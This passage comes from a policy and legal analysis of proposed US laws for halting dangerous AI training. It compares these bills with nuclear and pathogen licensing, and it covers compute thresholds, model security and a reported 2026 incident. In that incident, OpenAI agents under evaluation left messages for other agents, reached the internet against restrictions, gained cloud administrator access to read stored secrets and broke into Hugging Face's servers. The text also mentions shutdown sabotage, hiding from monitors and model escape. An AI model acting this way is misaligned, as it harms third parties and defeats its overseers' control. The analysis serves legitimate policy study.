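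If the Secretary did not rule on the hearing by day 45, the provisional order would lapse and no final order could follow. A second provisional order against the same work would require materially different facts. The NRC's commissioners face no such deadline when they review a ruling against a shutdown.

Because a provisional order expires after 45 days, a dangerous run could restart if an office missed a deadline. The lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025 lasted nearly that long, about six weeks. By contrast, a reactor that has breached a safety limit stays shut until the NRC acts. Congress could keep the 45-day limit but guard against missed deadlines by letting a judge extend the order once, for a week or two, if the government gave a good reason.

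### How a developer gets an order lifted

The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the criteria stated in it, or once the work would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer in writing. If the Secretary refuses, the developer can apply again, but the Secretary can summarily reject an application that contains nothing new.

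Fourteen days is less than half the time allowed for the hearing, so a developer in a hurry would probably ask for both on the first day. The hearing has other advantages, because the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order, which the NRC need not do for its early ruling. The Secretary must also show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, the same modest standard that the NRC uses.

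The bill makes no exception for classified information in these hearings. A Secretary who relied on the classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409 would seemingly have to give the company the result. Officials could share it only with company employees who hold security clearances, or leave it out of the case and lose some of their best evidence. The bill does allow classified annexes in reports to Congress, so the omission may be an oversight.

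Section 8 has no equivalent of the NRC's later full hearing, where the agency must meet a higher standard of proof. The Secretary could keep a model halted for years by renewing the order every 90 days, without having to meet that standard. A low standard is reasonable for the first six weeks, when officials may know very little, but it is hard to defend after the third renewal.

### What a judge could review

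No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45, a developer that had lost six weeks of training might never get a judge to consider whether the facts justified the order, and its only hearing would be the Secretary's. The timing seems acceptable under *FDIC v. Mallen*, but unlike in that case, nobody outside the agency would have reviewed the evidence first.

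Constitutional claims are an exception. A developer could argue at any time that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It is less clear whether the developer could sue immediately over a claim that the Secretary applied a valid section unconstitutionally in its case.

A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within ten days of the filing, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The judge may set aside or pause the order only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges deciding whether to pause an order usually consider whether the challenger will probably win, but here the judge would apparently have to decide first whether the order is lawful, which makes quick relief unlikely. The losing side has 30 days to appeal to the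 D.C. Circuit, and every court must give the case priority.

### A run that is still below the threshold

Section 8 covers the "development" of a frontier model, but the text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 58 days at full efficiency and would cross the threshold on the twelfth day. If the model started to attack other computers on day eight, it would not yet meet the definition, and the Secretary might not have the power to stop the run.

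The developer would argue from the past tense that the model isn't a frontier model on day eight, because nobody has yet trained it with more than 10^26 operations. The developer might add that the bill covers only models that someone has made available or used "in interstate or foreign commerce", and that nobody has done either with an unfinished model in a data center.

The Secretary would answer that a power over development must include its early stages. The bill also defines a frontier developer to include a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that a model can count as a frontier model from the start of training. An order can also restrict internal use, which would make little sense if the bill covered only products on sale.

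The answer about commerce seems right, but the developer has the better argument about the threshold. The phrase about initiating training still has a use on the developer's reading, because it covers a run that has passed 10^26 operations and is still going. Since judges now interpret statutes for themselves, the Commerce Department could not rely on a court to accept its view. It couldn't fix the problem by regulation either, because the bill lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

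The gap is narrower than it looks, because the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the total, so further work on an existing frontier model is covered from its first day. Only a new model trained from scratch is not covered at first, and a very large run would soon pass the threshold. Still, a developer that received an order on day eight would have a reasonable argument against it. The drafters could remove that argument by adding models that a company "is training or intends to train" above the threshold. They could also correct the definition of a frontier developer, which refers to a "subsection (l)" that does not exist in that section and is apparently an old label for the definition of a frontier model.

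### Penalties, and the clause that excludes other routes

Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over a 90-day final order. A rich company might still choose to pay, but the bill also lets the Attorney General go to court, where the judge must order compliance if the government shows that someone has violated the order or is about to. Willful violators could also go to prison for up to ten years, which an executive is likely to take more seriously than a fine.

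A company can't defend itself in such a case by arguing that a final order was invalid. Provisional orders are just as hard to challenge, because no court may review them yet. An executive could therefore face prison for defying a provisional order that no judge had examined, and courts might well object to that.

Section 8 would also become the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An action that ignored this clause would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. If the law had been in force in June 2026 and the Commerce Department had cited such a risk to justify its letter to Anthropic, the company could have insisted on the deadlines, the written criteria and the hearing.

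Whether the clause applies depends on the reason the government gives, though. An official who cited an ordinary national security concern instead of an imminent catastrophe could still try to use export law. The strictest procedure would then apply only to the gravest danger, which would give officials a reason to understate the danger. The clause would also do little about informal pressure, such as the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. It arguably covers such a request if the government bases it on catastrophic risk, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue.

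A different part of the bill bars states from imposing new duties on developers in three fields: risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state license for training would fall under outside auditing, because that field includes any approval for training that a state requires in order to reduce catastrophic risk. The list does not mention a state's power simply to order a halt. A state might therefore try to order one, and a developer would surely argue that a federal emergency power prevents states from doing so.

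### Section 8 beside the two precedents

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | NRC orders, 10 CFR 2.202 | CDC suspensions, 42 CFR 73.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default rule | Training is legal without permission | Nuclear work is illegal without a license | Work with select agents is illegal without registration |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Violations, potentially hazardous conditions or other sufficient facts | Failure to meet requirements, a need to protect public health and safety, or certain facts about the people in charge |
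| Speed | On service, usually after notice | On issue, if safety requires it or the violation was willful | Immediately on suspension |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable terms of up to 90 days | Until the NRC lifts it, unless the order sets an end | Until the CDC lifts it |
| Review | Hearing by the Secretary within 30 days, then the district court in Washington for final orders only | Early motion and full hearing within the NRC, then a court of appeals | Written appeal to the HHS Secretary, then a district court |
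| Restart | When the developer meets the criteria in the order, or when the order lapses | When the NRC is satisfied or relaxes the order for good cause | When the CDC is satisfied |

Section 8 gives developers better deadlines and restart conditions than nuclear or select-agent licensing does, but worse access to a court. It gives regulators much less power to order a halt than either precedent, because every halt depends on proving a catastrophic risk.

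The similarities do not show that the drafters copied nuclear or pathogen law. "Adequate evidence" is also the standard for suspending government contractors, so the phrase could have come from there. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the June draft's frontier provisions appeared to draw on state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

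### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a rival bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Companies would have to build and maintain the means to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down.

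The bill covers AI systems whose training and other development used more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices. If one of the chips in the earlier example rented for $2 an hour, that sum would buy about 1.8 × 10^26 operations at full efficiency, near the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Unlike a threshold fixed in operations, the dollar threshold would cover fewer systems as computing became cheaper, unless the agency changed it in its yearly review.

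To fall under the bill, a company must also make the system available to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model still in training has no outside users and has earned nothing. The bill does not list a halt in training among the actions the Secretary may order, although the Secretary may also order other proportionate measures, and "shut down" might include further training of a released model. The power therefore applies mainly to deployed systems. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) as a brake for use "as advanced AI systems are deployed".

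The Secretary can act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. These thresholds for harm are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, and several kinds of incident require no harm. But the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce act on a risk before anything has gone wrong.

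Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill the same week OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency pointed out that the attack might not have triggered the emergency power, because it began in an internal evaluation. The government could argue that a test ends once the model is breaking into another company. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a good reply. The simplest fix would be to exempt only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

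The appeal is faster than under section 8. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer, after which silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a final version. But the order never expires, and the bill does not require the Secretary to state what would end it. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum, although the Secretary must offer a hearing before imposing the penalty.

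The AI Kill Switch Act has stronger rules for preserving evidence and checking compliance than Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and its operating records and confirm that it has complied, and officials must verify this by audit, on-site inspection or other means. Section 8 imposes no such duties and gives the Secretary no right to enter a data center. The kill-switch bill is slower at the start, however, because companies have 15 days to report an incident. A dangerous system might run for two weeks before anyone in the government knew.

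### A ban on superintelligence, and a gate before release

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a much stricter proposal on September 3, under which Congress itself would stop the work, without an official having to find a danger or sign an order. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, proposes a permanent ban on developing and deploying artificial superintelligence. It also proposes a pause on all "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models.

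The pause reverses the incentives in the FRONTIER Act, because training stays illegal if the new agency is slow, whereas under the Act it resumes if the Secretary of Commerce is slow. The summary describes no equivalent of the provisional certificates that let pathogen laboratories keep working in 2003. The sponsors presumably want the delay, since they think the companies are racing ahead without adequate precautions.

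The summary doesn't define "advanced AI", and its definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "easily be modified" to match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Lawyers could argue about whether some models already on the market meet that test.

The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the ban somewhat differently from the summary. In the release, the ban extends to systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, whereas in the summary the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. A developer whose model had once resisted a shutdown would therefore be a criminal under the release's version but might only have to repair the model under the summary's.

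Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, so this comparison with nuclear law does not extend to the licensing of reactors.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took a narrower approach in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would require developers of the most powerful systems to join a federal evaluation program before deploying them. The text on Congress.wiki defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", including by publishing it as open source. A company could therefore train such a system and use it internally without deploying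 it.

A violation carries a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act set maximum fines, whereas this minimum would prevent a sympathetic official from reducing the fine to a token amount. The gate might work well for a model with dangerous customers, but it would not have applied to the training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026.

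### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Bill | Could it stop training? | Could it stop a deployed system? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Yes, though perhaps not a new run still below 10^26 operations | Yes | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Probably not | Yes | Introduced July 23, 2026; last recorded in committee |
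| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, by law and without an order | Yes, if it is superintelligent | Announced September 3, 2026, before its sponsors had released the text |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | No | Yes, if its developer skips the evaluation program | Introduced September 29, 2025; last recorded in committee |

None of these bills had become law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and Science Committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the House might combine the bill with others from the June draft and vote in December. By December 1, however, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

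According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes affects the emergency orders, so section 8 may be unchanged, including the problem with "was trained".

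The AI Kill Switch Act was in committee at the end of August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Support for the Sanders–Casar bill was unclear when Sanders and Casar announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they do not agree on a model. Hendrix notes that Lieu and his fellow chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the June draft, saying that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A bill that combined Lieu's and Trahan's might be better than either, because Lieu's has the stronger rules on preserving evidence and checking compliance, while Trahan's has the power over training.

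## What an AI law would license, detect and secure

Nuclear and pathogen inspectors can usually identify what the law covers. Enriched uranium is scarce, hard to make and radioactive, and a given kilogram can be in only one place. A listed microbe is easier to hide, and a laboratory can grow more of it, but a genetic test will identify it. AI training has no comparable object. It consists of calculations on chips that can just as well run finished models or simulate the weather, and it produces a file that can be copied.

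The file is also small. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 13 minutes. A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. An agency therefore has its best chance of control before or during training, while the work still needs that many chips.

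Pathogens are a better precedent than uranium for controlling something that can be copied, because one stolen vial can be grown into many. The select-agent rules therefore regulate the rooms where a microbe is kept and the people who handle it, as well as the microbe itself. An AI law would need similar rules for the places where a model is stored and the people who have access to it.

### What the law could attach to

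Chips are the nearest thing in AI to enriched uranium. A few factories make almost all high-end chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Barnett thinks officials could track new chips much more easily than chips already on the market. A chip register would show who could train a large model, but not who was training one.

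A data center is harder to hide than a chip because it needs a building and a lot of electricity. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the advocacy group ControlAI, would require a license for data centers and cloud providers that operate above 10^17 operations a second, the equivalent of 100 chips performing 10^15 operations a second each. Even at full efficiency, those 100 chips would need about 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, so nobody could realistically train a frontier model in one unlicensed data center.

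Developers could evade this rule through distributed training, which splits a run among several sites. A thousand such data centers could together finish the run in about twelve days if the connections between them didn't slow the work. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but he concedes that a competent operator might disguise it.

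The law could also license the training run itself. ControlAI would require a license for runs above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and applicants would have to submit plans for managing risks and shutting systems down. Licensing runs would work well with a power to halt training because the license would cover the same activity that the agency might later stop. But outsiders can't easily see how large a run is, so inspectors would depend heavily on the developer's records.

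Measured capabilities track the danger most closely. Executive Order 14409 already relies on a classified test of cyber skills, and ControlAI would forbid some abilities, such as escaping an assigned environment, in models of any size. But a capability test can't decide whether training may begin, because the model doesn't exist yet. Barnett adds that existing benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

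Model weights are the equivalent of a vial of a select agent. A rule on possessing weights would cover thieves and later owners as well as the company that trained the model. It would do little about weights that a developer had already published.

| Hook | What it catches | What it misses | Rough cost of inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Anyone building up the capacity to train | What the chips are doing; smuggled stock | Low for new chips, high for chips already sold |
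| Data centers | Nearly every site that could train a frontier model alone | Runs split among small sites | Moderate: visits, power records and checks on the work |
| Training runs above a threshold | The activity that a halt would stop | Efficient runs below the threshold | Moderate, if the developer's records are honest |
| Measured capabilities | Dangerous models of any size | Dangers that arise before the test; abilities outside it | High, because experts must test each model |
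| Model weights | Theft, transfer and later modification | Undeclared copies; published models | High, because copies are easy to hide |

An AI law would probably need several of these controls, each for a different purpose. A register of data centers would show the agency where a large training run could take place. A license for large runs would set conditions the agency could enforce. Capability tests would help it decide when to stop a run, and rules on weights would govern what the developer did with the model afterward.

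Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take the NRC as one of their models for AI regulation. They suggest requiring developers to prevent the theft of weights and to use air gaps, which keep a computer off outside networks, much as a reactor must have built-in features to prevent accidents.

The FRONTIER Act has a far weaker form of registration. Under section 4(k) of the U.S. House text, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years may not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts but nothing about safety, and the section gives officials no grounds to reject it. Failing to file costs $10,000 a day, so a company could ignore the requirement for a year for $3.65 million.

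### How a fixed threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example based on an estimated threefold gain each year. If a model took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022, about 1,000 would have been enough in 2024. That estimate is at the low end of the range Barnett reports, 3 to 60 times a year.

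Suppose in July 2026 a developer needs exactly 10^26 operations to train a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. The compute needed for an equally capable model would fall as follows. The tenfold rate only illustrates a middle value.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in July 2027 | Compute needed in July 2028 | Time on 100 chips in July 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
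| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 3.5 years |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | About 4 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | About 3 days |

A fixed threshold of 10^26 would stop covering new models of this kind almost immediately, since even a 1 percent improvement would bring the training run below it. A threshold of 10^25 would cover them for about two years at the slow rate and less than seven months at the fast one. At the fast rate, a data center that needs no license under ControlAI's rule could train the model in three or four days by 2028.

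The last row is probably too alarming. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the run. One estimate of the total gain over a decade is 22,000-fold, but the paper suggests it could be only 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 operations, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. A single chip in the example could perform 10^16 operations in ten seconds, so the finding doesn't settle what would happen at 10^22, but it is a reason not to assume that methods developed for giant runs will help small ones equally.

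*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that most progress at the frontier came from larger training runs, and that improvements developers shared raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5 over the period studied. But the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. If the least efficient developer needed 10^26 operations, the most efficient might need about 1.6 × 10^24, so a compute threshold that covered the first could miss the second.

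Developers can also improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three: letting a finished model work longer on each answer, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning toward the total, but not the compute a model uses to answer questions. A small model trained on a large one's outputs would normally fall outside the Act's definition.

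The bill's rule for updating the threshold makes the problem worse. Section 3(f) requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best covers the models that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If smaller runs become dangerous, following this instruction would mean lowering the threshold, but the same section allows the Under Secretary only to raise it. The Under Secretary must consider an increase at least every two years.

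There is a reasonable case for letting officials raise the threshold, because many harmless models will exceed 10^26 operations as computing becomes cheaper, and the rules would burden companies that pose little risk. Congress may also be reluctant to let an agency expand its own jurisdiction by lowering the threshold, but an AI law could allow this after notice to Congress, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for new nuclear materials.

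### What a halt requires technically

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Barnett and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international agreement to restrain AI development. They distinguish the ability to restrict training from the abilities to restrict inference (running a model) and post-training (further work on a model after its main training). A government that acts late needs all three abilities, because a dangerous model may already exist.

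They also give each measure a preliminary grade for readiness. A high grade means that no technological hurdle remains, a medium grade that real-world use would take significant effort, and a low grade that not even a working prototype exists. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and restricting work at the data center level all get high grades. Required reports on what models can do, outside evaluations and protected channels for whistleblowers do too. Protecting weights gets a medium grade. Software that monitors what chips are doing gets a low grade, as do chip features that would report a chip's location or enforce limits on its use.

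Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for a halt, including an emergency response to a disaster and a moratorium on making new AI chips. All require substantial control over computing hardware, and most depend on some measures with low grades. This is discouraging for a global halt, in which rival governments would have to verify each other's compliance.

A US order against one known company would need much less. The agency would have to know which data centers the company used and be able to enter them and disconnect or switch off the chips. The technology for all of this exists. Blocking one run while allowing other work on the same chips is harder, because such detailed control would depend largely on the software and chip features with low grades. A complete stop may therefore be easier to verify than a limited one, though it would do more harm to the developer.

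Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require restricting research, since better algorithms would keep reducing the hardware that a dangerous project needed. Governments might have to track researchers and interview them regularly. Neither nuclear licensing nor the FRONTIER Act's emergency order is a close precedent for controlling AI researchers so broadly, and a temporary order against one model shouldn't require such control.

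A halt becomes much harder once a model has escaped. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system still confined to data centers. They don't know whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers, and they list options as drastic as cutting power to parts of the electrical grid. An agency would need to act well before it had to consider such measures.

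### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of triggers

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a practical case for comparing the triggers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on May 12, and an agent gained forbidden internet access on May 26. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4 the agents caused an outage in an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, made repairs and let the cybersecurity evaluations resume. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet, and on July 11 and 12 they broke into Hugging Face.

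Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. The agents had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, connected its agents to the attack on July 20, and disclosed this publicly on July 21. It then quarantined the weights of the internal research model mainly responsible.

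An NRC official can order a stop when there is no longer reasonable assurance that work is safe, even if nobody has been hurt. By late May, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them off it. An official could fairly have said then that the company's controls were unreliable. The case for a stop grew stronger after the alarm on June 27 and again after the outage. A stop in late May would have come about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

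It could also have addressed part of the cause, because OpenAI later found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. Stopping only the July evaluation would not have affected that training. But a low standard permits officials to act but doesn't require them to. OpenAI staff saw the June alarm and let the work continue, and NRC officials drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse but never issued it.

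**Breach of registration conditions.** Under a rule like the select-agent program's, the result would depend on the agency's conditions. If one had barred models under test from reaching the internet, the company would have breached it on May 26, even if no one could show that the access was dangerous. The agency could have suspended the registration as soon as it learned of the breach. The condition could also have required staff to stop the work themselves, as a reactor's technical specifications do, which would probably have made this the quickest of the three triggers.

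OpenAI's leaders apparently did not understand the importance of what the team had seen in May. A condition that depended on what senior executives knew might therefore have had no effect until July. A better rule would require any employee who discovers a breach to report it to a named official inside the company, who would have to tell the agency within a day or two. Select-agent laboratories already have a responsible official for this kind of duty.

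The FRONTIER Act's trigger, imminent catastrophic risk, would have been the hardest to use. In May and June, the Secretary would have had to infer a risk of very large harm mainly from misconduct inside OpenAI's own systems. The case became stronger, though still disputable, when the agents attacked another company on July 11. But the Secretary would also have needed to know whose agents they were, which the public learned only on July 21.

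| Trigger | Earliest reasonable date for a stop | Who had the information | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of reasonable assurance | Late May | An OpenAI team | Officials must decide that the doubt is serious enough |
| Breach of registration conditions | May 26, or when the agency learned of it | An OpenAI team by late May | Somebody must have written the right condition |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | July 11, and disputable even then | Hugging Face knew of the attack by July 16, OpenAI of its own role on July 20 | The Secretary must show a risk of very large harm |

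All three triggers would have failed without information from inside OpenAI. If the agency had relied on public announcements, it could have acted no earlier than July 21, two days after the company began stopping the runs. An order could then have controlled the restart but not prevented the attack.

Existing state laws don't appear to have required a report of the break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm to people or property. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to establish. According to Mission Local, a California official told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not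 meet the threshold" for a report.

The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its list of reportable incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it had facts supporting a reasonable belief that it had lost control. If forbidden internet access in late May counted, officials could have known by about the end of the month. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a developer could argue that it still controlled a model that briefly reached the internet. Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced dangerous skills or exposed a security failure, which would cover the May events more clearly.

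The agency would also need its own right to investigate. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the incident but restricted what they could cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as July 7 to July 13, while Mission Local gives June 26 to July 13. On either account, the reviewers were not asked to cover the first warnings in May, and they agreed not to judge how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response had been. A federal inspector with power over restarting the work would need to examine both.

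### What it would mean to secure a model

Securing an AI model is harder than taking back plutonium or locking a laboratory freezer, because training creates many copies. A developer spreads the weights over many chips and saves checkpoints, which are copies from different stages of the run. Barnett warns that even tamper-proof logs might miss a copy extracted from the hardware, and that the developer could extract one more easily than an outsider could.

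Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty, because a government would have little reason to believe a rival's claim that it had deleted a model. A domestic agency has more ways to check, since it can take statements under oath, protect employees who report a hidden copy, and ask prosecutors to charge executives who lie. These methods can't prove that every copy is gone, but a laboratory's inventory has a similar limit, since it can't rule out that someone once took a sample.

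To reach a workable secured state, the developer would first stop the run and list every copy of the model it knew about. It would then delete the copies it didn't need and put the rest in encrypted storage without a network connection. The developer and the agency could each hold part of the key, so that neither could restart the model alone. The agency would also need to watch the developer's other chips, because anyone using a hidden copy would need chips to run it.

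OpenAI took a step in this direction when it quarantined its research model's weights. But according to Axios, the agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud and read 956 stored secrets. An inspector would have needed to find out what those secrets gave access to before accepting that the weights were secure.

Quarantine is usually a better initial order than deletion. If an honest developer deletes its only copies, the model is permanently lost, along with investigators' best evidence of what went wrong. A dishonest developer could keep a copy and claim to have complied. Deletion makes more sense once officials have finished investigating and decided that no version of the model should run again.

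Once a developer has published a model's weights, an agency cannot secure them again. Researchers are trying to design models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy much less useful, but Barnett and colleagues rate that idea low on readiness. For now, an AI agency would have to protect weights before anyone released them.

### Is licensing AI feasible at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are skeptical of licensing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat it as one of several "nonproliferation" policies, which try to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, and that criminals would ignore a licensing law. They also worry that depending on a few approved companies would make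 society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defenses against misuse, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

Compute thresholds are becoming less useful, which supports much of this argument. Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". Even some people who want stronger regulation accept that part of the technology cannot be recalled. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law and has called for slower frontier development, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can download and alter many existing models.

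Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, draw a different conclusion from some of the same difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models can spread widely. They want regulators to see what developers are doing before release, and they propose safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly including licenses.

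Barnett accepts that falling costs could eventually make control infeasible, particularly if one consumer chip became enough to train a dangerous model. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he concludes that governments should act while chips and factories are still concentrated. They could slow the spread of chips by encouraging small customers to rent computing power through the cloud instead of buying their own hardware. He also recommends transparency measures, which could include resident inspectors modeled on the NRC's.

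Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument if the goal is to permanently prevent anyone from having a capability. Their objection is weaker against a power to stop dangerous work at known frontier developers. Zhu ran an unregistered laboratory in Reedley, but the CDC could still stop unsafe work at USAMRIID. OpenAI is a large company that uses huge data centers and wants to keep doing business in the United States, so a stop order could reach it even if the order could not reach a criminal with a downloaded model.

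The time gained from such an order depends on how fast efficiency improves. With a threefold yearly gain, a rival with a tenth of the computing power could match a halted model about two years later, and with a sixtyfold gain it could do so in less than seven months. Defenders of licensing would use that time to fix the vulnerabilities the model could exploit, which is the kind of defense Narayanan and Kapoor favor, so licensing is compatible with their approach if the agency works quickly. Mark and Scher, who support requiring approval for AI models, warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for this. Under the FRONTIER Act, even a simple change to the compute threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after the final rule appeared, so most of a seven-month lead could be gone before the new rule applied.

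## Free speech and clear authorization: legal limits peculiar to AI

An AI developer fighting a federal halt could claim that building a model is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that Congress never clearly gave the agency power over AI training. A reactor owner can seldom make either argument, because a reactor communicates nothing and the Atomic Energy Act expressly provides for reactor licenses and their suspension.

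### When code counts as speech

Courts first considered whether code is speech in disputes over encryption. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get the State Department's permission to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper describing it. The department refused. He sued and won, according to an essay on the legal site Lawfare. The district court held that the paper and the program's source code, the human-readable version that programmers write, were both speech. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, so that opinion isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating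 it.

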